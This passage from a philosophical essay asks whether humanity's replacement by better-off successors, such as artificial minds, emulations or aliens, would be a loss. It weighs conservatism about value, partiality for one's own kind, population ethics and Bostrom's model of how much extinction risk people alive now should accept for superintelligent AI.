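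He suggests that we think of existing things as having a status we must respect, not just extra value. This could forbid replacing them at all, or at least when the only purpose is to get something better. It would also express more naturally Cohen's complaint about treating a statue as a vessel for value. But such a status offers less protection in the gentle story, where nobody destroys anything. A couple who don't want children aren't treating humanity that way, though a government that urged them to stay childless to make room for happier beings might be. Respect for humanity's status would then rule out a planned replacement but not an unplanned one, unless it also required us to keep humanity going. Bader notes that Cohen did think we must sometimes preserve valuable things, not merely refrain from destroying them.

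*Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo 2024) questions whether there is any defensible limit to how much negative welfare humanity's final value can outweigh. Fanciullo imagines an indefinitely long future in which every human life is barely worth living. He then makes the lives slightly worse, one at a time, until every one is barely not worth living. He expects even those who believe in humanity's final value to say that extinction would be better than the last future in this series. So at some point in the series, survival stops being better than extinction. If that happens as soon as total welfare falls below zero, humanity's final value can outweigh almost nothing. If it happens later, any exact point seems arbitrary.

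Defenders might say that final value and welfare differ so much in kind that we can't rank every pair of outcomes precisely, just as we can't say whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. Fanciullo replies that there must still be a first future in the series that is definitely worse than extinction, and that defenders can't justify placing it at one point rather than another.

His argument shows that nobody has a principled way to decide how much better successors would have to be to justify replacing humanity. It is less convincing as a reason to reject final value altogether, because the same problem arises whenever different values compete. Nobody can say how many broken ankles we should accept to save Venice from the sea, yet few people conclude that its beauty is worth nothing beyond the pleasure it gives visitors. Still, the view offers limited practical guidance, because someone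 who doesn't know how much better successors must be can't say which ones we should refuse.

### Species, capacities and history

Humanity's final value might come from its biology as a species, its capacities or its past. If it comes from biology, we need to explain why traits that evolution happened to select should matter so much. Pugh and colleagues think Cohen can avoid this difficulty because he need not claim that human nature is better than the alternatives. If we had evolved differently, that other nature would have been the one to conserve. But this reply relies heavily on the fact that our nature is the one that exists, and a conservative still has to say what is good about it.

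Frick bases humanity's final value on our capacities, such as reason and language. Successors with all of these capacities would also have final value, but replacing humanity with them could still be a loss. *Eve* has the beauty that makes *David* valuable, but it is a different work. Similarly, our capacities can explain why humanity is worth preserving without making everything that shares them interchangeable with humanity. Still, the loss seems smaller if everything that made humanity valuable continues elsewhere.

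A second story about Michelangelo suggests that history matters too. Pugh and colleagues imagine that he has enough material left to make *Eve* without touching *David*. As soon as he finishes, he thinks of a still better statue that he could make only by destroying *Eve*. They find the case for replacing *Eve* much stronger than the case for replacing *David*, although *Eve* also exists and is beautiful. They suggest this is because people have long admired *David*, which has a unique place in the history of art. If they are right, Cohen gave too much weight to mere existence. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) raises a broader doubt, arguing that Cohen's examples fit ordinary theories of value just as well as conservative ones, though it offers a different example that does favour his view.

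Although no successor could have lived through our history, successors might continue it, as each human generation continues a history it didn't live through. If they did, a conservative who cared about humanity's past would have less reason to object to them.

### What would have to survive

The simplest answer to what should be preserved is the biological species, but *Homo sapiens* could outlast most of what people value in it. Finneron-Burns describes a future in which every human being leads a wretched life, and suspects that most people would not say humanity had survived. The species could also disappear without an obvious loss. She quotes Bostrom's view that changing so much that we could no longer interbreed with present-day humans might be very desirable, depending on what we had become.

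Perhaps minds like ours are what must survive. Mogensen tests this with emulated minds, which are computer programs that reproduce the workings of scanned human brains. He imagines a future with no human organisms but billions of these minds, each with a psychology and virtual body much like ours. This is terminal extinction, yet many of us would value it very differently from human extinction as we usually picture it. Much depends on whether the emulations are conscious, since otherwise they would resemble us only outwardly. It matters less whether anyone survives being scanned. Even if each emulation is only a copy of the original person, a population of copies might continue humanity, just as children do without being the same people as their parents.

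A third possibility is a continuous culture. Frick imagines humans continuing as a series of separate generations, each starting from scratch with no knowledge that earlier ones existed. He says the species survives in this case, but much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. The example is persuasive, but it shows only that biological survival isn't enough, not that a continuous culture would be enough without human beings.

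Someone might instead require that the values governing the future develop from ours through changes we could endorse. As Mogensen notes, our present values are no doubt wrong in various ways, so the aim can't be to keep them fixed. The requirement is met if a society comes to treat animals better because people find the arguments convincing, but not if its rulers alter people's brains to stop them objecting.

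These criteria can give very different dates for the end of humanity. A line of descent could last five hundred generations, or about 12,500 years, without children ever seeming very strange to their parents.

| Generation | What has happened by then | Who would say that humanity has ended |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Small genetic changes have added up, and people could no longer have children with humans of today. | Those who require the biological species |
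| 200 | Everyone is an emulated mind with a virtual body, and the last organic bodies have died. | Also those who require living human bodies, whatever the species |
| 300 | The company that runs the computers has made each new generation a little more obedient, and nobody can now object to its rule. | Also those who require values reached by changes we could endorse |
| 400 | Minds have merged, and nobody has a separate self or feels envy or grief. | Also those who require minds like ours |
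| 500 | Teaching has gradually died out, and each generation starts from scratch. | Also those who require a continuous culture |

None of these endings has an exact date. Every generation up to the hundredth could have children with the one before it, so no birth marks the end of the species. The order of the endings also depends on the details of the story. If there were no company, and people chose to merge after centuries of open debate, someone who cared about values might think that humanity was still flourishing in generation 400, while someone who cared about minds like ours would mourn its loss.

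A conservative may object even to slow change. Cohen called it "ghastly" to imagine a man replacing his flesh, piece by piece, with perfect artificial parts. He wanted All Souls, his Oxford college, to keep its identity, but not to stay exactly the same. Pugh and colleagues build on this by distinguishing merely gradual change from "organic" change, which respects a thing's form, function and history. A glass tower in the middle of the quad would spoil the college however slowly the builders worked, while electricians could wire the building in a week without harming its character. Pugh and colleagues admit that the idea is hard to make precise. By this standard, longer and healthier lives in the first hundred generations seem acceptable, but the company's interference does not. The move to emulation is harder to judge, because it preserves people's memories and ways of life but leaves no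 one with a human body.

The successors who replace us in the gentle story were never human, but they could learn mathematics and music from the last humans and develop both further. If humanity is a continuous culture, it survives the handover, and a conservative has no reason to object. A conservative also has no reason to object if what matters is values we could endorse and the successors hold them. The handover is a loss only if humanity's survival requires our species, our bodies or minds like ours. Frick's list of valuable capacities can't justify that requirement, since these successors could have every capacity on it.

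## The view that we may favour our own kind and its projects

Someone can agree that the successors would have every capacity worth having and still want humans to go on because they are her own kind, without thinking humans are better. Similarly, a father pays for his daughter's music lessons whether or not she is more talented than the girl next door. Cohen's remark that "they are us" appealed to this kind of attachment, but the moral philosopher Bernard Williams defended such attachment at greater length.

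### Williams and the benevolent aliens

Williams wrote *The Human Prejudice* (2006) against philosophers who condemn "speciesism", the practice of giving a being's interests more weight because of its species. They complain that anyone who puts humans first must believe that humans have greater cosmic importance. Williams denied that there is any cosmic scale on which humans could rank high or low. Humans are important to us, and he found it unsurprising that our ethics reflects this.

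Critics also ask why being human should justify helping one person rather than another when being white does not. Williams replied that racists and sexists seldom cite race or sex alone as their reason. When challenged, they make false claims about intelligence or character. But we treat "it's a human being" as a reason in itself. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how rational they are.

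Williams admitted that this difference doesn't clear us of prejudice, but he thought his opponents were in no better position. Peter Singer, the best known of them, holds that killing a person is especially serious because of capacities such as self-awareness and rationality. If those capacities count because we value them, being human can count for the same reason. If they count because they make the universe better, the argument again relies on a cosmic scale of value.

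Singer is a utilitarian, and utilitarians often appeal to an impartial observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. Williams doubted that they had ever seriously imagined this. He thought that anyone who took on every pain in the world, even for a few seconds, would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu objected that Williams had left out happiness. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams and suspects that no amount of pleasure would console such an observer. If so, the observer would react in much the same way to a planet of successors, unless they never suffered. The argument is therefore a reason to distrust the impartial standpoint, but it gives no reason to think that an impartial observer would favour humans over their successors.

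In Williams's hardest case, at the end of the essay, benevolent and reasonable aliens arrive who are much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture is destructive, so they propose to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams imagined humans dividing into collaborators and resisters, with the resisters appealing to loyalty to their species much as Basque separatists appeal to loyalty to the Basques. He thought loyalty to our species is an ethical idea we already have but rarely need to state, because no other animal on Earth can argue with us.

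Williams then made the case harder by supposing that the aliens, who know our history well, conclude that we are beyond reform and that things here will never improve until somebody removes us. Collaborators who rely only on principles they share with the aliens might have to agree. If they hesitate, they can't be sure their reluctance isn't another self-serving prejudice. Williams wrote that the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

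Singer answered that he is "on the side that does what is right". He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could ever find no alternative to removing us, but said that if one did, he would set tribal instinct aside. Savulescu wrote that we might have reason to create "vastly superior lives, rather than continue the human line", though he accepted that self-interest could justify fighting back. Grau objects that appealing to self-interest changes the subject, because Williams asked whether someone who believes in universal principles could justify resistance on moral grounds.

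Singer's answer is consistent, but it assumes that we can work out what is right without already taking a human point of view, and Williams denied that. The alien story is a weaker argument against a gentle replacement. We sympathise with the resisters largely because the aliens are about to manage or kill them, and many impartial moralities forbid that too. If people freely have fewer children and newcomers settle the empty places, there is no invader, and resisters would have to oppose their neighbours' decisions to have fewer children.

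### Family loyalty or racism

Nina Panickssery compares humanity to a family in her essay *Why I am not a successionist*. She grants that a definition of moral value that counts only biological humans would be hard to justify. She objects to replacement because she prefers her own kind, a preference she describes as hardwired. She wouldn't have her relatives killed or sterilised to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people, and she feels the same about humanity. She would accept very gradual change if each generation came from the one before and endorsed what was happening, which is how she sees our evolution from apes. She contrasts this with a case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet.

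Being hardwired doesn't justify a preference, since we may be just as naturally inclined to hurt people who oppose us. Her family example is also persuasive in large part because it involves killing and sterilising, which would be wrong whoever the victims were. A closer parallel to the gentle story is a family whose last couple chooses to have no children and leaves the house to delightful strangers. Their relatives might find this sad, but few people would think the couple had done wrong.

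Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, try to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable favouritism. You may save your drowning brother instead of two drowning strangers, but you may not save one stranger instead of two because he shares your race. John Cottingham suggests that favouritism is justified if it belongs in most plausible accounts of a flourishing human life. Racial favouritism fails this test because societies flourish more without it, but Pugh and colleagues worry that it would pass if the facts were different. A more robust test, which they also discuss, is whether the relationship behind the favouritism has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake.

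They apply this to humanity in two more cases involving burning buildings. In the first, you can save either a permanently unconscious human or a benevolent alien with all the capacities of a person, and they think you must save the alien. In the second, the human is also a person, and they find it at least plausible that you may save the human. The justification would be a shared history in which only humans, of all animals, developed the powers that make us persons. They consider this reason very weak, and they aren't sure it would survive scrutiny at all.

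The charge of prejudice is partly about how someone holds a view, and a person might hold a mistaken view without prejudice. *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* defends Shelly Kagan's claim that one can be a speciesist without being prejudiced, though it concedes that many philosophers find his argument unsatisfactory.

Preferring humans to successors who don't yet exist could resemble racism even if it has no victims. Suppose a man is dismayed to learn that in three hundred years, through intermarriage and free choices about children, nobody in his country will have his skin colour. His dismay harms no one, but it still looks racist. A woman who is dismayed that nobody will speak Basque in three hundred years doesn't seem racist at all, because she cares about a language and the lives people have made in it.

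Partiality for humanity can be an attachment to a shared history and way of life, or to a genome. The cultural attachment is more respectable, but it gives us less reason to exclude successors who take up our culture, just as someone who wants the Basque language to survive has less reason to exclude newcomers who learn it.

Grau faces the same difficulty. Savulescu argues that species membership is arbitrary because it depends on facts such as who can interbreed with whom. He imagines discovering that half the human population is made of silicon rather than carbon, and expects we wouldn't much mind. Grau replies that we would still regard these people as human, because our ordinary idea of a human being is older than the biologist's and doesn't depend on it. This is a good answer to Savulescu, but if silicon people can be human in the sense that matters, artificial successors who grow up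 among us might be too.

### What we need later generations for

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks how you would feel if you knew that you would live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He expects you would feel profound dismay. He doubts that many of us would first weigh the end of all joy against the end of all torture to decide whether the news was good or bad, and he takes this as a sign that we care about more than getting the best consequences. Some work would also lose its point, such as cancer research, which may not succeed for a long time and is valuable mainly because of the many people it would eventually help.

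Most of the dismay at the asteroid might come from the deaths of people we love. In Scheffler's infertility scenario, based on P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone alive has a normal lifespan but nobody can have children, so that explanation doesn't apply. Scheffler still expects widespread "apathy, anomie, and despair", as quoted in a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

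Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, had already argued that claims like Scheffler's are exaggerated. People graduate, marry, travel and write books within their own lifetimes, and someone who delivers the mail may not care about leaving a trace for thousands of years. Trisel is probably right about much of ordinary life, so Scheffler may be wrong about the despair. Much science, politics and building would still lose its purpose.

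Successors follow us in the gentle story but not in the infertility scenario. Whether they would be an adequate substitute depends on why we want later generations. Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, gives four kinds of reason: interest, valuation, reciprocity and love. All of them come from our existing attachments, not from a duty to promote the good. Crocker (2021), in *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?*, tests them on imaginary aliens and concludes that they have more to do with culture than with human descent.

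Reasons of interest arise because the value of our own activities depends on what happens after us. Successors would satisfy many of these reasons. For example, they could use and extend our mathematics. But a cure for human cancer would be useless once the last human had died, and so would most of what we had learned about raising human children.

Reasons of valuation arise because people who value something normally want it to last. Crocker imagines that aliens crash-land on Earth when the youngest people in James's infertile world are in their seventies. The aliens have little of their own culture with them and eagerly take up ours, and they are soon debating with the surviving humans whether Hamlet was truly mad. Crocker thinks the survivors might still regret the end of their species, but much less than if human culture were ending too. With artificial minds, he thinks almost everything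 depends on whether they could be conscious. A machine that experienced nothing could store *Hamlet* but not appreciate it.

Crocker also reverses the example. Aliens kidnap the residents of Calgary and raise their descendants to know nothing about life on Earth. These descendants are as human as we are, yet he thinks our only reasons to care how they fared would be benevolence and perhaps love.

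Reasons of reciprocity rest on mutual dependence. Later generations depend on us for their existence and for the world they inherit, and we depend on them to carry on what we have begun. Successors whom we designed and taught would have almost the same relationship with us as our grandchildren do, but a species that evolved here millions of years after our extinction and never learned of us would not.

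Love is the hardest of the four to transfer. Scheffler illustrates it with Bennett, who wanted animals descended from members of his species to go on existing, not just animals that fitted some biological or psychological description. Our descendants would satisfy him however much they had changed, but aliens would not, and artificial minds would satisfy him only if being our creations made them our descendants. We might come to love aliens or artificial minds anyway, as people love adopted children, but that needn't stop us caring what happens to humanity, just as parents who adopt a second child still care what happens to the first.

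How well successors could replace us therefore depends on which of our reasons for caring about humanity's survival matter most. Scheffler's main explanation for our concern is that meaning in our lives depends on contributing to the well-being of later people. Contributing to the well-being of successors could provide much of that meaning, as Danaher argues of artificial offspring. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, thinks attachment to humanity explains our concern better. If he is right, we could have reason to grieve humanity's end even if we knew that our successors would make excellent use of everything we left them.

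### Who could finish what we have started

Scheffler mostly gives reasons to preserve what we already value. Bennett's regret about unfinished endeavours concerns what they have yet to achieve, and Knutzen tries to turn Bennett's personal preference into a reason that other people could share.

Knutzen's argument applies only to projects with a goal. Science qualifies because it aims at a systematic understanding of nature, which we can get closer to. Art, on this account, has no such goal. Picasso reportedly said after visiting the cave paintings at Lascaux that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. We can want art to continue, but it makes no sense to want it finished. Knutzen also thinks that the pursuit of a just world gives us no reason to keep humanity going, even though it might seem the most important unfinished project. We ought to make institutions just if people will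 be living under them, but that doesn't give us a reason to make sure that there will be such people.

The value of finishing such projects is separate from welfare. Knutzen compares two futures with the same average welfare: a long one in which a small population gets far with its projects, and a shorter one with many more people and more total welfare but less progress. Knutzen finds the long future more meaningful and thinks this gives us some reason to choose it, though perhaps not a decisive one.

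Knutzen explains how people can share in an achievement they don't live to see by imagining a relay race that lasts several lifetimes. If the team wins, the early runners have won too. Knutzen has human runners in mind, but the comparison works just as well if the last runner is an artificial mind that takes the baton. If aliens in another galaxy finished physics long ago, we don't share in their achievement, because they were a different team in a different race. Successors who learned our physics and continued it would be running for our team. It is less clear that we would share in the success of beings who ignored our work and started again.

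Some projects can't be passed on to others. For example, only a novelist herself can overcome her shyness, though another writer could finish her book after her death. If humanity's business includes overcoming its own cruelty or settling the quarrels between its own peoples, successors who were kind from the start wouldn't complete it. But these are mainly moral tasks, and Knutzen denies that moral tasks are a reason for humanity to continue.

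Knutzen relies most on the kind of unfinished business that more capable minds could take over and might finish sooner. If what matters is finishing it, this is a reason to hand it over. Knutzen also accepts that the argument would no longer apply if humanity ran out of valuable goals to complete. Bennett's preference doesn't have these consequences, because he wanted the adventure to continue among descendants of his species, even if others would be better at it. But then his objection to replacement comes from love of his own kind, and the unfinished work adds little to it.

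### How far partiality can go

Partiality may permit us to prefer the human future and work for it without showing that it is better than the successor future. Similarly, a man who saves his brother instead of two strangers needn't claim that this is the better outcome. An outsider who compared humans with an equal number of better-off successors would have no reason to share our preference. Once the successors existed, they could favour their own kind on the same grounds. Our preference also gives us little authority over one another, just as a woman's longing for grandchildren doesn't oblige her daughter to have children.

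The preference may also weaken as the gap in welfare grows. Pugh and colleagues suggest that what we owe to persons, human or not, might always take priority over partiality, which would then do little more than break ties. On that view, if we count the happiness of possible successors at all, successors with a lifetime welfare of 51 would outweigh the same number of humans at 50. If we may instead count each human life one and a half times, humans at 50 would count as 75, so we could refuse successors at 70 but not at 80. If we may count each human life three times, we could refuse successors at 140 but not at 160. However large the multiplier, some successors would be well off enough to outweigh the humans, just as you may save your brother rather than two strangers but hardly rather than two thousand.

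But the strangers in the water will die without help, and partiality gives way much more readily to other people's needs than to the prospect of making them happier. Nobody expects parents to exchange their child for one who would enjoy life ten times as much. Successors who haven't been created don't need anything, and a multiplier is appropriate only if the happiness they would have is already a reason to create them.

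## The view that creating new lives adds no value

Many people doubt that the happiness of someone who doesn't exist yet can be a reason to create her. In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." If he is right, a couple has no reason to have a child for the child's own sake, even if her life would be wonderful. The prospect of a planet full of wonderful successors likewise gives humanity no reason to make way for them.

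In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) shows how much ordinary thinking relies on this idea, although he ends by rejecting it. When a government makes roads safer, many of the people it saves later have children and start lines of descendants. The descendants' combined welfare is usually far greater than that of the people saved, yet Broome knew of no economist who counted it when valuing road safety. A shortage of resources can't explain this omission, because if each new person takes more from the rest of us than her own life is worth, the same must be true on average of people already here, and nobody wants to be rid of them.

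### Nobody has a claim to exist

According to the principle of neutrality, which Frick defends, adding a life worth living makes a world neither better nor worse. Hardly anyone is neutral about every kind of life, because creating someone who will only suffer seems plainly bad. The procreation asymmetry is the combined view that adding a life not worth living makes a world worse, but adding one worth living doesn't make it better.

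Some philosophers state the asymmetry as a claim about what we ought to do. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, imagines a Good Future with a hundred billion billion flourishing human lives and an Extinct Future with none. If the choice between them affected nobody else, the asymmetry would permit either. On the total view, by contrast, turning a one-in-a-billion chance of the Extinct Future into the same chance of the Good Future would justify destroying ten times the total welfare of the eight billion people now alive.

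If the asymmetry is correct, neither future humans nor successors have a claim to exist, and the crowded future is no better for containing more lives. The interests of people now alive then carry great weight. These interests count against the handover if the last human generation would be lonely and despondent, but they count for it if its members would be happier without children and the successors would look after them in old age.

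### Broome's objection

"Neither better nor worse" might mean "equally good". Mogensen explains the problem with this reading using tables like the ones below. Ana exists whatever happens, and Ben exists only if somebody creates him. The numbers give lifetime welfare, and a dash means the person never exists.

| World | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | — |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 6 |

If adding Ben is neutral in this sense, A is exactly as good as both B and C, so B and C are equally good. But B and C contain the same two people, and C is better for Ben and worse for nobody. C is therefore better than B, which is a contradiction.

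A defender of neutrality can reply that some options are neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as each other. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between staying with his mother, who desperately needed him, and leaving to join the Free French. Perhaps neither choice was better, but they weren't equally good either, since slightly improving one wouldn't have made it better than the other. If adding Ben is like this, A can be neither better nor worse than B or C even though C is better than B. This removes the contradiction but leads to a second problem.

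| World | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| D | 5 | — |
| E | 5 | 1 |
| F | 4 | 4 |

Neutrality implies that E is not worse than D. F is better than E because the same two people exist in both, and in F they have more total welfare and share it equally. If F were worse than D, then D would also be better than E, which neutrality rules out. So F is not worse than D. Yet F differs from D only in that Ana has one less unit of welfare, which is bad, and Ben exists, which is supposed to be neutral. We would expect a bad change and a neutral change to be bad overall. Broome calls this neutrality "greedy" because it cancels out the harm to Ana.

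Broome thinks greedy neutrality has absurd consequences. He expects global warming to kill tens of millions of people over the centuries. He also expects it to change how many people ever live, because the dead would have had descendants and because mass migration affects birth rates. If these changes in population are neutral in the greedy way, they could cancel out the harm of all those deaths, and we would have to conclude that global warming is probably not bad. Broome therefore gives up neutrality as a claim about value. He thinks there can be at most one level of welfare at which adding a life makes no difference.

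Greediness also weakens the protection that the slogan seemed to offer people now alive. Steele (2022) points out that under neutrality, enough additional good lives could offset an extreme deterioration in present ones. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, gives an example in which two people fall from welfare levels of 30 and 40 to 3 each, while a hundred new people come into existence at 3. Under neutrality, this apparently can't count as a change for the worse. The argument assumes that many small gains to newcomers can outweigh two large losses, and Rabinowicz admits that not everyone will accept this. Anyone who accepts it may be unable to object on grounds of welfare to successors who impoverish the last humans.

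### Frick's and Rabinowicz's replies

Frick rejects what he calls the decomposition principle, the assumption that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must be bad.

Everyday choices give some support to the idea that a neutral change and a bad one can add up to a change that isn't for the worse. Suppose you can't rank a career as a lawyer against one as a potter, and the potter's salary then falls by £100 a year. The pay cut is bad, but you probably still can't rank the two careers. If so, moving from law to the lower-paid pottery career isn't a change for the worse, even though it combines a neutral career switch with a bad pay cut.

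Rabinowicz makes a similar point by distinguishing two meanings of "neutral". It might mean that a change leaves the value of the world exactly as it was, and it would be strange if such a change could cancel anything. But it might also mean that a change makes the world neither better nor worse. On the second meaning, adding Ben leaves us with a world we can't rank against the original, so we have no reason to expect later gains and losses to count as they did before.

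Rabinowicz also has to explain why we can't rank adding a happy person against not adding one. Sartre's student had to choose between very different values, but adding a happy person seems only to provide more of one value. Rabinowicz answers that one thing is better than another if we are required to prefer it, and that two things are "on a par" if we may prefer either. One reasonable person might welcome any new life with a welfare above 10, while another might set the threshold at 30.

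His theory scores a world by subtracting a threshold from each person's lifetime welfare and adding up the results, for each threshold in the range of reasonable ones. One world is better than another if it scores higher at every threshold in the range. If each world scores higher at some thresholds, the two are on a par. For example, D scores 5 minus the threshold, while F scores 8 minus twice the threshold. F scores higher at thresholds below 3 and D at thresholds above 3. If reasonable thresholds fall on both sides of 3, we may prefer either world.

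Rabinowicz adds that Broome's alternative also has trouble with global warming. Broome thinks there is a single neutral level but that its location is vague. In the example with a hundred newcomers, the change is for the better if the neutral level is 1 and for the worse if it is 3. Broome would have to say it is indeterminate which of the two worlds is better, which is hardly more helpful than saying they are on a par. This seems a fair reply, but it doesn't make neutrality any more useful for judging large decisions.

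Rabinowicz's theory also has an unexpected consequence for replacement. Suppose reasonable thresholds run from 0 to 100, and consider again the choice between ten billion humans at a welfare of 50 and ten billion successors at 80. Each of these futures is on a par with having no such people. But the successors score higher than the humans at every threshold, because we subtract the same total from both populations. The successor future is therefore better than the human one, and would still be better if the handover reduced the welfare of people already alive by less than 300 billion units in total. If only four billion successors could exist, they would score higher than the humans at thresholds above 30 and lower at thresholds below 30, so the two futures would be on a par.

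Someone can be neutral about creating happy people and still think that, if anyone is going to live in the future, it should be those who would have the best lives. So neutrality alone doesn't rule out replacing humanity with an equal number of successors who would live better, whereas a person-affecting view does.

Mogensen describes a different reply that Frick later preferred, in which the ranking of two worlds can depend on what else we could have chosen. If D and F are the only options, D is better, since everyone in F is worse off than Ana is in D. If E is also available, it is worse than D, because we could have chosen F and it would be unjust to leave Ben at 1. E is no worse than D only when F isn't available, so the steps of the argument are never all true at once. Mogensen objects that D, E and F might come about naturally, without anyone choosing between them. It is hard to see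 why F should be worse than D only if someone made a choice. The objection matters here because a new intelligent species could evolve after us without anyone deciding that it should.

Neutrality might survive as a claim about duty. Broome suggests that a couple could make the world better by having a child and still do nothing wrong by not having one. Thomas develops this idea but finds that the resulting judgments can form a cycle. Suppose we can create no one and leave Ana with a welfare of 100, create two people so that all three have 105, or create the same two at 125 with Ana at 95. We ought to choose the second option over the first, because it benefits Ana and gives the newcomers good lives. We ought to choose the third over the second, because the same people exist and are better off on average. Yet we may choose the first over the third, because we needn't harm Ana to create anyone.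 On this view, the living can refuse to make sacrifices for successors who might never exist, but if successors will exist anyway, their welfare counts as much as anyone else's.

### Whether the asymmetry favours extinction

The asymmetry can seem to favour the empty future. Nils Holtug imagines the last few people on Earth deciding whether to have children. If they had billions of descendants, a few would surely be miserable. Under the asymmetry, the misery of those few counts against creating them, but the happiness of the rest doesn't count in favour of creating them, so it seems better to let humanity die out.

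Mogensen replies that this argument relies on the decomposition principle, which believers in the asymmetry already have good reason to reject. He also answers the argument more directly by introducing a third person, Cleo.

| World | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 5 | — | — |
| H | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| I | 5 | −1 | 5 |

By neutrality, outcome G is not better than outcome H. Outcome I seems better than H, because Cleo gains more than Ben loses. If it is, G can't be better than I, even though outcome I contains a life not worth living. The asymmetry therefore doesn't by itself make extinction desirable. A future with a few miserable people among many happy ones needn't be worse than no future, though one with a great many miserable people might be.

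Uncertainty raises the same problem for a single life. Thomas imagines creating Eve, who will have a welfare of 100 if a coin lands heads or tails and −1 if it lands on its edge. A rule of minimising expected harm would forbid creating her, because it counts only the tiny chance of a bad life. Any child might turn out to be miserable, so the rule would forbid all procreation and the creation of any successors. Thomas thinks it more plausible to judge Eve's prospects by her expected welfare, which would make creating her permissible but not required.

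Mogensen's second result is less welcome to anyone who wants humanity to continue.

| World | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| J | 5 | — |
| K | 6 | 1 |
| L | 5 | 5 |

Neutrality implies that L is not better than J. But L is better than K, because the same people have more welfare and share it equally. So K can't be better than J, even though it differs from J only in that Ana gains and Ben exists, with a life worth living. Neutrality is "greedy" here in that adding Ben cancels out the good of Ana's gain. In the same way, our survival might bring scientific progress, or preserve something with final value, and still not be better than extinction, because the added lives could neutralise those goods. This is awkward for Frick, who accepts neutrality and wants humanity's final value to explain why we should survive.

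Rabinowicz's arithmetic suggests that the difficulty is serious. Suppose the thresholds still range from 0 to 100, every future person has a welfare of 50, and humanity's continued existence adds a million units of value. At the highest threshold, each new life counts as −50. If only 10,000 more people ever live, survival is better than extinction at every threshold. If a million more live, survival is worse than extinction at the highest threshold but still better at the lowest, so the two are on a par. The case for survival thus weakens as the number of future people grows, which is odd. A defender could lower the top of the range below 50, but then creating ordinary good lives would make the world better, contrary to the view.

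Those who favour successors over an empty future face the same difficulty, because the successors' own lives could neutralise whatever else was good about having them.

### Benatar and negative utilitarianism

Benatar's claim that coming into existence is always a harm rests on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure within a single life. He thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to benefit from it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists who is deprived of it. On this view, every pain makes existing worse than never existing, and no pleasure makes it better.

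Mogensen argues that this is the decomposition principle again, and that Benatar's own views give him reason to reject it. Benatar says we should be indifferent between never existing and a life with only mild pleasure and no pain, which we can score as 1 in each of two periods. A life that scores 5 in the first period and −1 in the second seems better than the mild life, since the joy outweighs the pain, so it can't be worse than never existing. Benatar could avoid this conclusion only by denying that it is ever worth going through some pain for greater happiness at another time.

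Even if Benatar's argument were sound, his objection would not apply to successors who never felt any pain or frustration, though it would apply to Shiller's successors who look for love and usually fail to find it.

Negative utilitarianism ranks outcomes by how much suffering they contain, and gives happiness no weight or uses it only to break ties. Karl Popper inspired it by writing that pleasure can't outweigh pain, though he later rejected this reading. In 1958 R. N. Smart objected that the theory implies it would be right to use a weapon that killed everyone instantly and painlessly, because everyone would have suffered at least a little if they had lived.

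Mogensen points out that the objection overlooks animals. Human extinction wouldn't end suffering, and an engineered pandemic that killed every human would probably spare most distantly related species. Negative utilitarianism implies that everything that can suffer should go extinct, and it supports human extinction only as part of that. Successors would add suffering of their own, so a negative utilitarian would prefer whichever future, human or successor, contained less suffering, including the suffering each population caused animals. Few contemporary philosophers take the theory seriously, according to Mogensen, but the procreation asymmetry preserves part of Popper's idea.

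### Counting only people alive now

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers how much risk people now alive should accept to get AI far more capable than humans, counting only their own interests. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without such AI. If it arrives safely, its medical advances keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it now has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%.

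A second model allows for waiting. Safety research reduces the risk each year, but meanwhile people die of other causes. If the initial risk is 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best launch date under Bostrom's formula is a little over nine years away, when the risk would still be about 19%.

Bostrom presents this as one part of a fuller view. He leaves future generations and the moral status of digital minds to other work, and he says the models don't by themselves support any particular policy. He suggests at most that we might move quickly to the point where such AI is possible and then be ready to pause briefly before deploying it. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent.

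The model leaves out people's concern for what happens after they die, which Scheffler's asteroid example suggests they have. Including this concern may change the result less than one would expect. If each person valued humanity's survival as much as all 40 of their remaining years, the acceptable risk would fall only from 97% to 94%, because 1,400 years is so much more than 40.

A more damaging objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the expected fraction of people who die. Suppose we could give 3% of the world's population 1,400 years each by killing the other 97% for certain. The average would be 42 years per person, slightly more than the 40 we can expect now, so this would count as an improvement under the simple model. Most people would call it mass murder. The model goes wrong because it adds up years of life without regard to who gets them and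 who dies for them, so one can reject its conclusion and still be neutral about creating happy people.

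## Whether more lives or better lives make a future better

Anyone who thinks that new happy lives improve the world must weigh their number against their quality. Most people would agree that a hundred billion excellent lives are better than one excellent life. It is much harder to say whether they are better than ten trillion lives barely worth living. The answer partly determines which successors would be an improvement on us.

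### Adding up the four futures

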